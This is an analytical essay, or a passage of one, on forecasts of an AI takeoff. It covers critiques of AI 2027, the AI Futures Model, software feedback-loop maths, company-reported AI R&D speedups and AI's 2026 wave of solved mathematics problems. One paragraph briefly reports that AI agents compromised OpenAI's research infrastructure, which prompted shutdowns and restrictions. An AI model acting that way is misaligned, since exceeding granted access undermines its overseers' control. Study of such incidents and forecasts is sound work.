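An AI that is superhuman at biology or business might need practice in laboratories and companies, just as Google's Waymo project has spent years improving self-driving cars by watching what goes wrong on real roads. When Waymo rented a parking lot beside two apartment buildings in San Francisco, nobody foresaw that the idle cars would honk at one another in the middle of the night. Kokotajlo and Lifland make the last step, to superintelligence, somewhat larger to allow for its breadth, but they still count it in years of software research, which AI then does up to 2,000 times faster. If the step also required one year of experience that nothing could speed up, the whole takeoff would last almost two years instead of ten months. This objection applies less to the earlier milestones,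 because AI research takes place mostly on the company's own computers.

Finally, Newman cites Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than expected, even when you take the law into account. Kokotajlo replied that this restates the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long projects take. The forecast does include long delays, since its range for superintelligence extends beyond 2100. Newman grants that it allows for some surprises and questions only whether it allows for enough.

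### titotal's objections

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), by a pseudonymous computational physicist, examined a companion forecast of when the superhuman coder would arrive. That forecast extrapolated the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. In some versions, each doubling of this length takes less time than the last, so the curve reaches infinity on a fixed date, as computer power did in Yudkowsky's 1996 argument. This happens however short the tasks are at the start.

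titotal argued that the choice of curve was arbitrary and that the model had very little support from data. A graph that the AI 2027 team had shared also didn't match what the model typically produced. Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, conceded the mistake about the graph and several others, and awarded titotal $500. He defended the use of judgement where no data exist, and argued that a flawed model was still worth publishing if nobody had a better one. His updated version moved the median to around 2029 or 2030, but still gave a 25 to 40 percent chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. In titotal's view, most of the objections applied to that version too.

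The takeoff forecast starts from the superhuman coder's arrival, so it doesn't depend on that curve. But the complaint about missing data applies to it at least as strongly, because its multipliers are guesses about AI systems that didn't exist. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate from.

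### The AI Futures Model

That month they and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, published a replacement called the AI Futures Model. It models both the progress towards full automation of coding and the takeoff afterwards. It also includes growth in computing power and in the number of researchers, which the old takeoff forecast left out.

With Lifland's median settings, the forecast date for the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from smaller speedups before that milestone. The old timelines model had implicitly assumed that if AI made research twice as fast, software would improve twice as fast forever, without ideas getting harder to find. Corrections like this changed the forecast more than new evidence did. That supports titotal's general suspicion of the original model, though titotal emphasized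 a different error.

The takeoff became slower too. In the old simulation, each doubling of the multiplier took about 70 percent as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, with improvements in research taste alone, each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the last. If the first doubling took four months, ten doublings would take 13 months at the old ratio and almost nine years at the new one. Growth in computing power and better coding make the model's takeoffs faster than this, and in 38 percent of simulations the doublings speed up even without them. After adjusting for what the model omits, Lifland estimated a 30 percent chance of getting from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year, and a 60 percent chance within three.

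Research taste matters so much because coding eventually stops being the bottleneck. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) treats taste and coding as one skill, so it makes no prediction about the takeoff. It notes that the takeoff could be faster if superhuman taste made AI development orders of magnitude more efficient.

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added the time it takes to train a new model before anyone can benefit from better software, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. This training time is a serious problem for the original forecast's final step, in which the multiplier doubles three times in 58 days, because each new generation of AI would have less than three weeks on average to improve the software and train its successor.

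### How the dates compare with events so far

The takeoff forecast begins in March 2027, so none of its dates has passed, but some of the scenario's earlier predictions can be compared with what happened. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found in February that measurable progress was at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, which they later revised to 75 percent. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, was 74.5 percent in mid-2025, below the predicted 85. OpenAI's annualized revenue, about $20 billion, was slightly ahead of the prediction. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

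The speedup of research from AI, which matters most for the takeoff, was the furthest behind the predictions. In a 2026 follow-up, Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the AI 2027 team's own estimate, this speedup was only 17 percent of what they had predicted for that time. A reply from the AI 2027 side stressed that leading AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Revenue shows that customers find AI useful, but it is indirect evidence of how much AI speeds up research.

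Kokotajlo's median forecast for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August the team estimated that progress was running at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. At 75 percent, fully automated coding would arrive in mid-2027.

The largest revision came in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7, five months earlier than in the scenario. They took this figure from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speedup at less than 4 percent. They suggested several explanations for the error but reached no strong conclusion.

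The estimate of 1.7 covers all AI progress, whereas the takeoff forecast's multiplier covers only software. If half of normal progress comes from growth in computing power and AI hasn't accelerated that half, software must be improving about 2.4 times as fast as it would without AI. That is well below the 5 that Kokotajlo and Lifland expected from a superhuman coder. The 1.7 is uncertain, because METR would not be surprised by an overall pace from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

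All the team's forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. The original forecast's median was July 2027. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Within about 20 months, the team's expected dates moved years later and then most of the way back. The estimates of how many years the research would take humans alone, and the larger speedup multipliers, remain untested.

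## Forecast and measured speedups of AI research

AI 2027 bases its larger multipliers mostly on informal polls and judgement. Since it was published, forecasters have answered more careful questions about the pace of AI progress, and AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much faster they work. Some individual tasks are now done many times faster. The only independent estimate of the overall speedup in AI progress from inside a leading company is METR's, which put it at about 1.7x at Anthropic in October 2026.

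### What forecasters expected in 2025

In its August 2025 survey, METR asked how likely it was that, over some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow at least three times as fast as it did from 2018 to 2024. The *effective compute scale-up* from an old model to a new one is how many times more computing power a team would need to match the new model if it had only the old model's algorithms and about three months to adapt them to the additional computing power.

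It is hard to say when two very different models are equally good. Researchers have often compared models by how accurately they predict text, but this misses later improvements such as training models to reason. METR instead imagined a panel of experts who would use tests and other evidence to judge the models' relative economic value. People can make forecasts without anyone convening the panel, but two forecasters could imagine quite different verdicts. METR saw signs in forecasters' written explanations that some had understood the question differently.

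Only 18 people took part. Eight were experts with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The experts' median probability was 20 percent and the superforecasters' was 8 percent. Both groups thought the most likely cause was improvements made after a model's main training, and considered faster growth in computing power an unlikely cause.

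METR also asked both groups how likely threefold acceleration would be if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 percent, but the experts' barely moved, to 20.5 percent. The experts thought threefold acceleration more likely than not if an expert panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers. They apparently saw a large difference between completing a month-long project and replacing the people who choose the projects.

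The two groups disagreed much more about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy use in one year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5 percent for every event, while the experts' was above 18 percent. Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed that AI progress became three or even ten times faster, but the gap remained. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AI could do almost anything people can. Many superforecasters expected physical obstacles and human intervention to prevent such large effects even then.

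### The software feedback loop

The main reason to expect a large speedup is the software feedback loop, in which AI improves AI software and the better AI then improves it further. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argue that once AI can do all of AI research, this loop could make progress accelerate without any additional chips. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate a probability of about 60 percent that the loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about 20 percent that it would compress more than ten. A year of progress here means a year of total AI progress at recent rates, including the part that normally comes from more chips.

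These probabilities assume that AI has already automated the research, whereas METR's forecasters also had to judge whether that would happen before 2029. An 8 or 20 percent chance of threefold acceleration by then is therefore compatible with a 60 percent chance after full automation.

A simplified version of the loop shows what the result depends on. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, starting at 1, and let E be all the research effort so far. Suppose each doubling of E brings r doublings of A. Suppose also that twice as efficient software lets the same chips do twice as much research:

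A = E^r

dE/dt = c × A

Here c is a constant. Together the two equations give:

growth rate of A = r × c × A^(1 − 1/r)

If r is 1, software improves at a steady percentage rate. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and if it is below 1, each takes longer. At 1.2, one of Davidson's estimates, each doubling takes about 89 percent as long as the one before.

Converting this to years assumes that effective compute normally grows tenfold a year, with software and chips each contributing a factor of about 3.2. The table shows how many years of normal AI progress would happen in the first year after automation if the company gets no more chips.

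| Returns to research (r) | Software starts 3 times faster | Software starts 5 times faster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 1.2 | 2.2 | 8.3 |
| 1.5 | No limit after about 10 months | No limit after about 6 months |

With returns (r) of 0.7 and a threefold start, the year brings slightly less than a normal year's progress, because software has to make up for the missing chips. With a fivefold start, raising r from 1 to 1.2 more than triples the result. Nobody knows r nearly that precisely, because economists and AI researchers can only infer it by comparing how quickly software improved with how quickly research effort grew, and both are hard to measure.

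The last row reaches infinity, as Solomonoff's and Yudkowsky's equations did, so how far software is from its limits also matters. If better methods can make AI at most a thousand times more efficient, the loop could produce at most three years of normal AI progress on the same chips, however fast it ran. Ten years of progress would require a ten-billion-fold improvement.

To estimate how much room for improvement is left, Davidson and Houlden asked various people how AI could become more efficient than the human brain, and by how much. They call the resulting limits especially speculative. In a later reply to a reader, one of them accepted that the uncertainty was much wider than the model assumed, and that a wider range would make very dramatic accelerations more likely. A wider range could also include lower limits, which would make the loop stop early more often.

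### Experiments and chips

AI systems that do research need chips to test their ideas as well as to run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside its final training runs. If the number of AI researchers grows a thousandfold and the number of chips stays the same, each researcher can run very few experiments.

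How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments. Salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing earlier models, so suppose thinking has a weight of one third in research and experiments two thirds. With an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited thinking would raise total research effort only 1.5-fold, while with an elasticity of 1 the increase would have no limit. Two of Cunningham's coauthors, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, had earlier tried to estimate the elasticity from changes in the relative prices of researchers and chips, but their results were inconclusive.

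Eth and Davidson reply that there may be ways around both the large amounts of computing power that experiments need and the months it takes to train a new model from scratch. Better software can relieve the shortage of computing power. If a new method halves the amount needed to train a model, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. This works well if small experiments are good guides to what will work in the largest models, but much of the gain disappears if useful experiments have to grow along with those models.

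Cunningham and colleagues point to research suggesting that algorithms for a model's main training have improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold at small ones. Some improvements may therefore be worth little until a company has enough chips to use them. In an extreme case, software progress would stop helping soon after the supply of chips stopped growing. But companies may have found methods that suit enormous training runs because they were planning such runs. If the number of chips were fixed, researchers would have more reason to look for other kinds of methods.

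Automating only part of the work could also produce a short spurt of progress. If training a model involves two equally expensive processes and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper, the total cost falls by about half, and further progress on that process saves almost nothing more. Some methods are also near their limits. For example, code that already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can't become more than twice as efficient.

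### How strong the loop is in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate whether AI could now keep accelerating its own progress with no growth in chips or staff. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. In their data, doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points. They also assume that doubling research effort doubles software efficiency, which corresponds to an r of 1. For the acceleration to sustain itself, the resulting 4.5-point gain would have to double research effort again, which requires each point to raise research effort by about 15 percent.

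Cunningham and colleagues estimate the real figure from the fourfold gain in output that Anthropic's staff reported from using its Mythos Preview model. Anthropic's models had improved by 16 points over the previous year or so. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at about 9 percent per point, well below the threshold. They think even this is probably too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4- to twofold. If the true gain was twofold, each point was worth about 4 percent.

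The loop probably can't sustain itself yet, but that conclusion is less secure than the gap between a 9 percent gain per point and a 15 percent threshold suggests. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year. Epoch AI's newer best guess is that software efficiency has grown tenfold each year. With that figure and the same growth in effort, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent. A 9 percent gain per point would exceed that threshold, but a 4 percent gain would not.

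The average could also hide a recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress considerably, as long as companies keep adding chips and people.

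### What AI companies report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* contains some of the largest published speedups. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the company's code. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. The fourfold gain that Cunningham and colleagues use comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff. The median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower.

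Controlled tasks show even bigger changes. Anthropic asks each model it releases to make the code that trains a small AI run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The task suits AI well because the goal and scoring are fixed in advance. METR (2026) warns that agents may find good solutions to textbook problems like this without being able to improve the highly optimised methods that leading companies already use.

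Anthropic also makes an equivalence claim. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic says the work wouldn't otherwise have happened. The four years are therefore an estimate of the human labor the fixes would have required, like the years attached to GNoME's crystals, although the benefit is easy to see here because the errors fell so sharply.

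AI is also improving at less clearly defined research. Claude agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They recovered 97 percent of the performance lost by using the weaker supervisor, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers working for about a week. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing power. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

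In another test, Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models what they would have done next. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for the best model from November 2025. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researchers had made mistakes, the test tracks improvement between models but doesn't show that AI has better judgement than people.

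OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much the company's researchers use agents. In mid-August 2026, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less time in total than humans worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at public prices. Each researcher who ran experiments was running more of them than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the company's computing power had also grown a lot, so the increase can't all be attributed to AI.

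An agent's workday may achieve more or less than a person's, and people still had to supervise the agents. Over the previous six months, researchers had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time, and computing power may become a tighter limit.

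According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. If those tasks had once taken 26 percent of the time and now took none, Amdahl's law would give a speedup of only 1.35 times. AI also helps with the remaining 74 percent, so the real speedup could be higher.

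Safety measures can slow research while AI speeds it up. After agents compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure in July, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training, and later paused some training of its newest models for two weeks. When it then restricted its most capable model, Astra, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class work fell by 59 percent. Researchers moved most of that capacity to other models, but a chip working on an older model may contribute less to progress.

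### Faster tasks and faster progress

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

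Yet The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that, in an interview published on 29 November, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. He meant AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors. The situation may have changed in a few weeks, or the two statements may both have been true in October.

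Two different speedup figures could both be true if they use different baselines. Suppose research had become harder and Google DeepMind would have slowed to 70 percent of its old pace without AI. If AI brought it back to the old pace, research would be about 1.4 times faster than without AI, but no faster than the trend. AI 2027's progress multiplier uses the pace without AI as its baseline, while METR's survey uses the trend. An equivalence claim whose reference rate is today's pace requires progress to rise above the trend, even if AI has become indispensable for staying on it.

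The trend already depended on rapidly growing resources. Cunningham and colleagues assume that the number of researchers and the chips available for experiments have each been roughly tripling every year. If AI now supplies some of that growth, it may be doing a large share of the research while the trend line stays straight. Frequent releases are weak evidence of acceleration because a company can release four models in the time it used to take to release one and make the same total progress in smaller steps.

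The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that agents and developers at Google completed one complex code migration six times faster than they could have a year earlier. If such work had taken 20 percent of a project's time, doing it six times faster would make the whole project only 1.2 times faster.

The same arithmetic shows that a fourfold gain for each person at Anthropic is compatible with a much smaller gain for the company. If staff work four times as fast, and their work used to account for 55 percent of the time progress took, Amdahl's law gives an overall speedup of 1.7, which is METR's central estimate for October. The match proves little, because the 55 percent was chosen to fit and the poll took place seven months before October.

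Self-reports have been badly wrong before. In a METR experiment from early 2025, experienced open-source programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the result is weak evidence of today's speedup, but it is a good reason to discount people's estimates of their own. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that most of the other data are test scores, which may not reflect how much research AI has automated. Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to publish how they divide their spending between researchers, experiments and AI that does research. They also suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of research labour and computing power for experiments, to measure how easily each can replace the other. This would be expensive, though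 cheaper with AI labour in place of human labour.

A speedup of 1.7 is well below the threefold acceleration in METR's survey. For that acceleration to happen in time, progress must average three times the old pace over a two-year period ending no later than the end of 2028. If the pace at Anthropic is typical of the leading companies and is 1.7 times the old pace at the start of 2027, it would have to reach 4.3 times by the end of 2028, assuming it rises in a straight line. That would be a steep rise, but many forecasts now assume one at least as steep.

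### Scientists and the wider economy

Outside AI companies, the measured gains are smaller. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists and studied 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini. Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day, and on average they said it saved them just under seven hours a week. If they now do in 33 hours what used to take 40, they work about 1.2 times as fast and would make about 12 years of progress in a decade.

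Even 1.2 probably overstates how much the saved time accelerates science. It assumes that scientists spend every saved hour on equally useful research and that nothing else holds them back. They did put most of the time back into research, but about 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with about 25 percent who said it had shrunk. They also reported that they spent a lot of time checking AI's output and leaned towards safer questions. If experiments that AI can't speed up take half of a project's time, making the other half 1.2 times faster speeds up the project by only 9 percent.

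However, hours saved are an incomplete measure, because a scientist who uses AlphaFold may attempt a project that nobody would have started without it. Codreanu and colleagues found that specialised systems of this kind are widely used and highly cited. AI has also had a far larger effect on pure mathematics, which doesn't depend on laboratory work.

The growing backlog matters for forecasts because better AI could make it grow faster. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question they raise for policymakers and science funders. If laboratories can test 100 hypotheses a year, they will still test only 100 when the number of proposals rises from 200 to 20,000. Discoveries then increase only if AI is good at picking which 100 to test.

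Economic data show even less sign of a speedup. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres has so far raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent including the effects of the stock market boom. An economy growing 2 percent a year adds 0.6 percent in less than four months. Both figures measure extra spending, which could disappear if investment fell. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

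Businesses expect modest gains as well. In a survey of over 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years. New technologies often take years to show up in productivity figures, so the survey is weak evidence about the speed of research, but better evidence that faster AI research has not yet brought faster economic progress.

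### Forecasts that expected too little

Most AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress, even though its economic effects have been slow. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

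Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd's forecasts were bolder than most, but he predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. They reached 94 percent by September.

This record is a reason to give less weight to the superforecasters' 8 percent in METR's survey, and perhaps some reason to expect more than the experts' 20 percent. It is weaker evidence about their other answers. Test scores and revenue can rise faster than expected because companies buy more chips or a test turns out to be easier than it looked, without AI having sped up research very much. And someone who underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics may still be right that the world's energy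 use won't double in a year.

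## Mathematics in 2026: decades of solved problems in six months

In mathematics, a large speedup already extends beyond individual tasks to finished results. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. People and AI systems resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems in the six months before the post appeared in December, more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025.

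Proofs and counterexamples both count as resolving a problem. Every problem on the list counts once, so the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, adds no more to the total than the hundredth problem does. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with the company's internal Claude models and announced the result on 20 November. Pagel (2026) reports in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that Alpöge posted a four-page note along with 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

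djbinder credits the recent wave both to AI systems and to people who relied heavily on them. For the pace of mathematics it doesn't matter who had the ideas, but a count of what AI did by itself would be smaller. Epoch AI's *open problems*, a benchmark of unsolved questions, lists a problem as solved by AI only if the core ideas unambiguously came from AI. Epoch AI refused to count one solution because an author said it would be practically impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and AI reasoning.

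### From 32 problems to years

Mathematicians resolved fewer than 32 of the listed problems in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025. At that average pace, the 32 solutions from those six months would have taken more than 34 years, so progress was at least 68 times as fast as the average. If mathematicians had resolved 20 problems in the 34 years, for example, the six months would equal about 54 years of progress at the average pace.

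Before 2026, the most solutions in a single year was four. At that pace, 32 would take eight years, so the speedup would be 16-fold. The average is the better reference rate because nobody sustained four a year, but comparing the burst with the record helps check that it isn't just a lucky run.

It is somewhat unfair to compare an average year with six months that stand out because so much happened in them. If the preceding six months had brought no solutions, the speedup over the full year would be at least 34-fold instead of 68-fold, though the number of equivalent years would be the same.

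AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* offers a reference rate from a different list. Its researchers took conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, recorded when people had proposed and resolved them, and estimated a half-life of about 100 years. In other words, mathematicians resolve about half of the open ones each century. The time needed to resolve 32 out of 100 is then:

years = 100 × log₂(100/68) ≈ 56

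At the same rate, people would have resolved about 21 of 100 problems between 1992 and 2025, which is consistent with djbinder's count.

| Reference rate | Equivalent years in the six months | Speedup factor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best single year (4 problems) | 8 | 16 |
| Average of 1992 to 2025 | More than 34 | More than 68 |
| Half-life of 100 years | About 56 | About 110 |

AI Impacts warns that biases probably distort its estimate. For instance, a conjecture proved within a year may never become famous, which would make the half-life look too long. If the true half-life were 50 years, the result would be 28 equivalent years instead of 56. Ranking problems by mentions could introduce a similar bias into djbinder's comparison. A problem solved in 1995 had much less time to attract papers as an open question than one that stayed open until 2026, so the list may leave out some problems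 solved earlier.

*167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) gives a much larger number, 26,000 years of waiting "answered or claimed in nineteen months". The 167 years in the title are the age of the Riemann hypothesis, and the larger figure appears to be a sum of such ages over hundreds of problems. Such a sum measures how long people have wanted the answers, but it can't be read as years of progress because the problems were open at the same time. Five hundred open problems add 500 years of waiting every calendar year, however fast mathematicians are working.

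### OpenAI's 372 problems

In August 2026, Schneier and Rafi wrote in *AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* that AI was producing stunning results but was nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians. Less than six weeks later, on 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds of papers on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics.

According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI reported full solutions for 63 percent of the 372 problems in its release, or about 234, and special cases for another 27 percent. It had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model fully solved roughly 6 percent of them. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues value very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost the same, the total was between $400,000 and $4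 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 per full solution.

ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) is a longer list, ranked by importance using language models' pairwise comparisons. Leech and colleagues found apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 in the papers OpenAI released. With a half-life of 100 years, people would need about 29 years to resolve that many. If all 90 are full solutions, one company's release therefore contained almost three decades of progress on this list. The figure is lower than the 56 years for djbinder's top 100, but it leaves out everything that other companies and mathematicians did in those six months.

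Mathematicians were struck by how hard some of the problems were. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collects their first responses. Tim Santens had regarded one of the results, a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis, as "complete science fiction". Alpöge proved the full version about six weeks later.

Roman Sauer recognised his own work in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he considers as far apart as problems can be. The solutions used a favourite trick of his, which replaces a geometric space with a different kind of object, borrowed from the study of long-run average behaviour. They also drew on a paper in which he and Sabine Braun had used the trick, and on a paper by Hannah Alpert that took it further. Sauer called the solutions deeply creative. But some of the human work behind them was already in print, so the equivalent years don't measure what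 AI could have done alone.

### Famous problems and important ones

Papers may mention a problem often because a great deal depends on it, or because it is a good way to introduce a paper. The Riemann hypothesis is famous because many published theorems assume it, and proving it makes all of them unconditional. For other problems, the method that solves them matters more than the answer.

The ProofAtlas ranking only partly tests whether fame tracks importance, because its criteria include historical fame and public recognition as well as how central a problem is to its field and how far a solution would reach into others. The Millennium Prize Problems are a better test, because the Clay Mathematics Institute chose those seven in 2000, too early to have picked them to suit AI. Mathematicians had solved one by the start of 2026. Pagel lists solutions to two more in November, both produced with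 AI. At the earlier rate of one solution every 26 years, two would have taken 52 years. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that AI hasn't only been solving famous problems of little importance.

A more basic objection is that the most important goals in mathematics may not be problems with a yes-or-no answer. In *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, the number theorist Frank Calegari (2026) calls the October release a watershed but writes that it made very little progress on the central questions of the Langlands program, a vast set of conjectured links between number theory and other fields. In his view, even solving every problem in that program wouldn't "solve" number theory, just as the periodic table didn't solve chemistry.

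In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis writes that the main innovation in his most original paper was the language that made its headline theorem possible, especially two definitions. Other mathematicians later took up that language in a 700-page book. A count of solved problems would include the theorem only if it had been on a list of open problems, and would leave out the definitions either way.

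Calegari and Bessis have a good case against treating 32 problems as 34 years of progress in mathematics in general. The count measures one kind of output, and a field can become much faster at answering old questions without becoming equally fast at finding new ideas to organise them. Still, people rarely settle famous problems without new ideas, and Calegari sees some tremendous ones in OpenAI's papers. The search for new ideas has probably accelerated too, though nobody has measured by how much.

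### Are these the problems that suit AI?

A list like djbinder's can only include problems stated precisely enough that people can name them and agree on when they are solved. Such problems suit AI, which does best when the goal is clear. In early August, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reported that AI's greatest mathematical successes had come on questions posed by Paul Erdős, a 20th-century mathematician known for short, self-contained puzzles. By the end of November, AI had also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, so its successes no longer seem limited to such puzzles.

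The choice of problems still affects the success rate. OpenAI's model produced a result for about 9 percent of the 4,000 problems it attempted, whereas Leech and colleagues cite a rate of 45 percent from an earlier OpenAI announcement. Neither rate measures how AI would do on problems that nobody has yet stated clearly.

Another suspicion is that AI mostly finds counterexamples. A machine might refute a claim about all whole numbers by searching an enormous range of cases for a single number for which it is false, whereas a proof requires an argument that covers infinitely many cases. If most of the results were counterexamples, the burst of solved problems might reflect computing power and little mathematical insight.

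The evidence doesn't support this. Among the top 300 problems in djbinder's analysis, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. Leech and colleagues found nearly the same share in OpenAI's release, 78 out of 372, though the two counts probably overlap. Some counterexamples also take a lot of insight to construct, so even a larger share wouldn't have been conclusive.

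### When the listed problems run out

At the recent pace, people and AI systems would resolve the remaining 68 of the top 100 problems in about 13 months. These problems are probably harder on average, so they may take longer, but a fixed list can't sustain this pace for many years.

How many years of progress the 68 unsolved problems represent depends on how solutions are converted into years. If people resolve about 0.9 listed problems a year, the whole list represents around 110 years of progress, and the 32 problems solved so far account for a third of it. If the list instead has a fixed half-life, mathematicians would resolve fewer problems each year as fewer remained, so later solutions count for more years. The first 32 solutions then represent 56 years, and the next 32 would represent 92. A second six months with the same number of solutions could therefore look like steady progress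 or a sharp acceleration, depending on the conversion.

The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) argues that good problems could become scarce even though the supply of possible questions is unlimited. Anyone can ask for the 10^10^10th digit of pi, but finding it would probably teach nobody anything. A fruitful problem has to be hard enough to require new ideas and close enough to existing methods for people to learn from the attempt. Tao thinks AI is now using up such problems like a non-renewable resource.

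Many other lists are less selective. Left to Solve, a website where people can set their own AI agents to work, has collected 57,410 open problems and stated 1,939 of them in Lean. If AI resolved half of the collected problems in a year, the count would be huge but much harder to convert into years of progress, because mathematicians were never going to work on most of them. GNoME's crystals raised the same difficulty, because their replacement cost could far exceed their value.

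Mathematicians might also publish fewer problems. Dave Anderson's *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* (2026) compares a list of open problems to a bullseye painted on a field. Anyone can now give a chatbot a link to a well-regarded mathematician's conjecture, add some encouragement and wait an hour or two. If researchers kept their best questions private for this reason, the public count of solved problems could fall while AI's ability kept rising.

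### Computer-checked versions of two famous proofs

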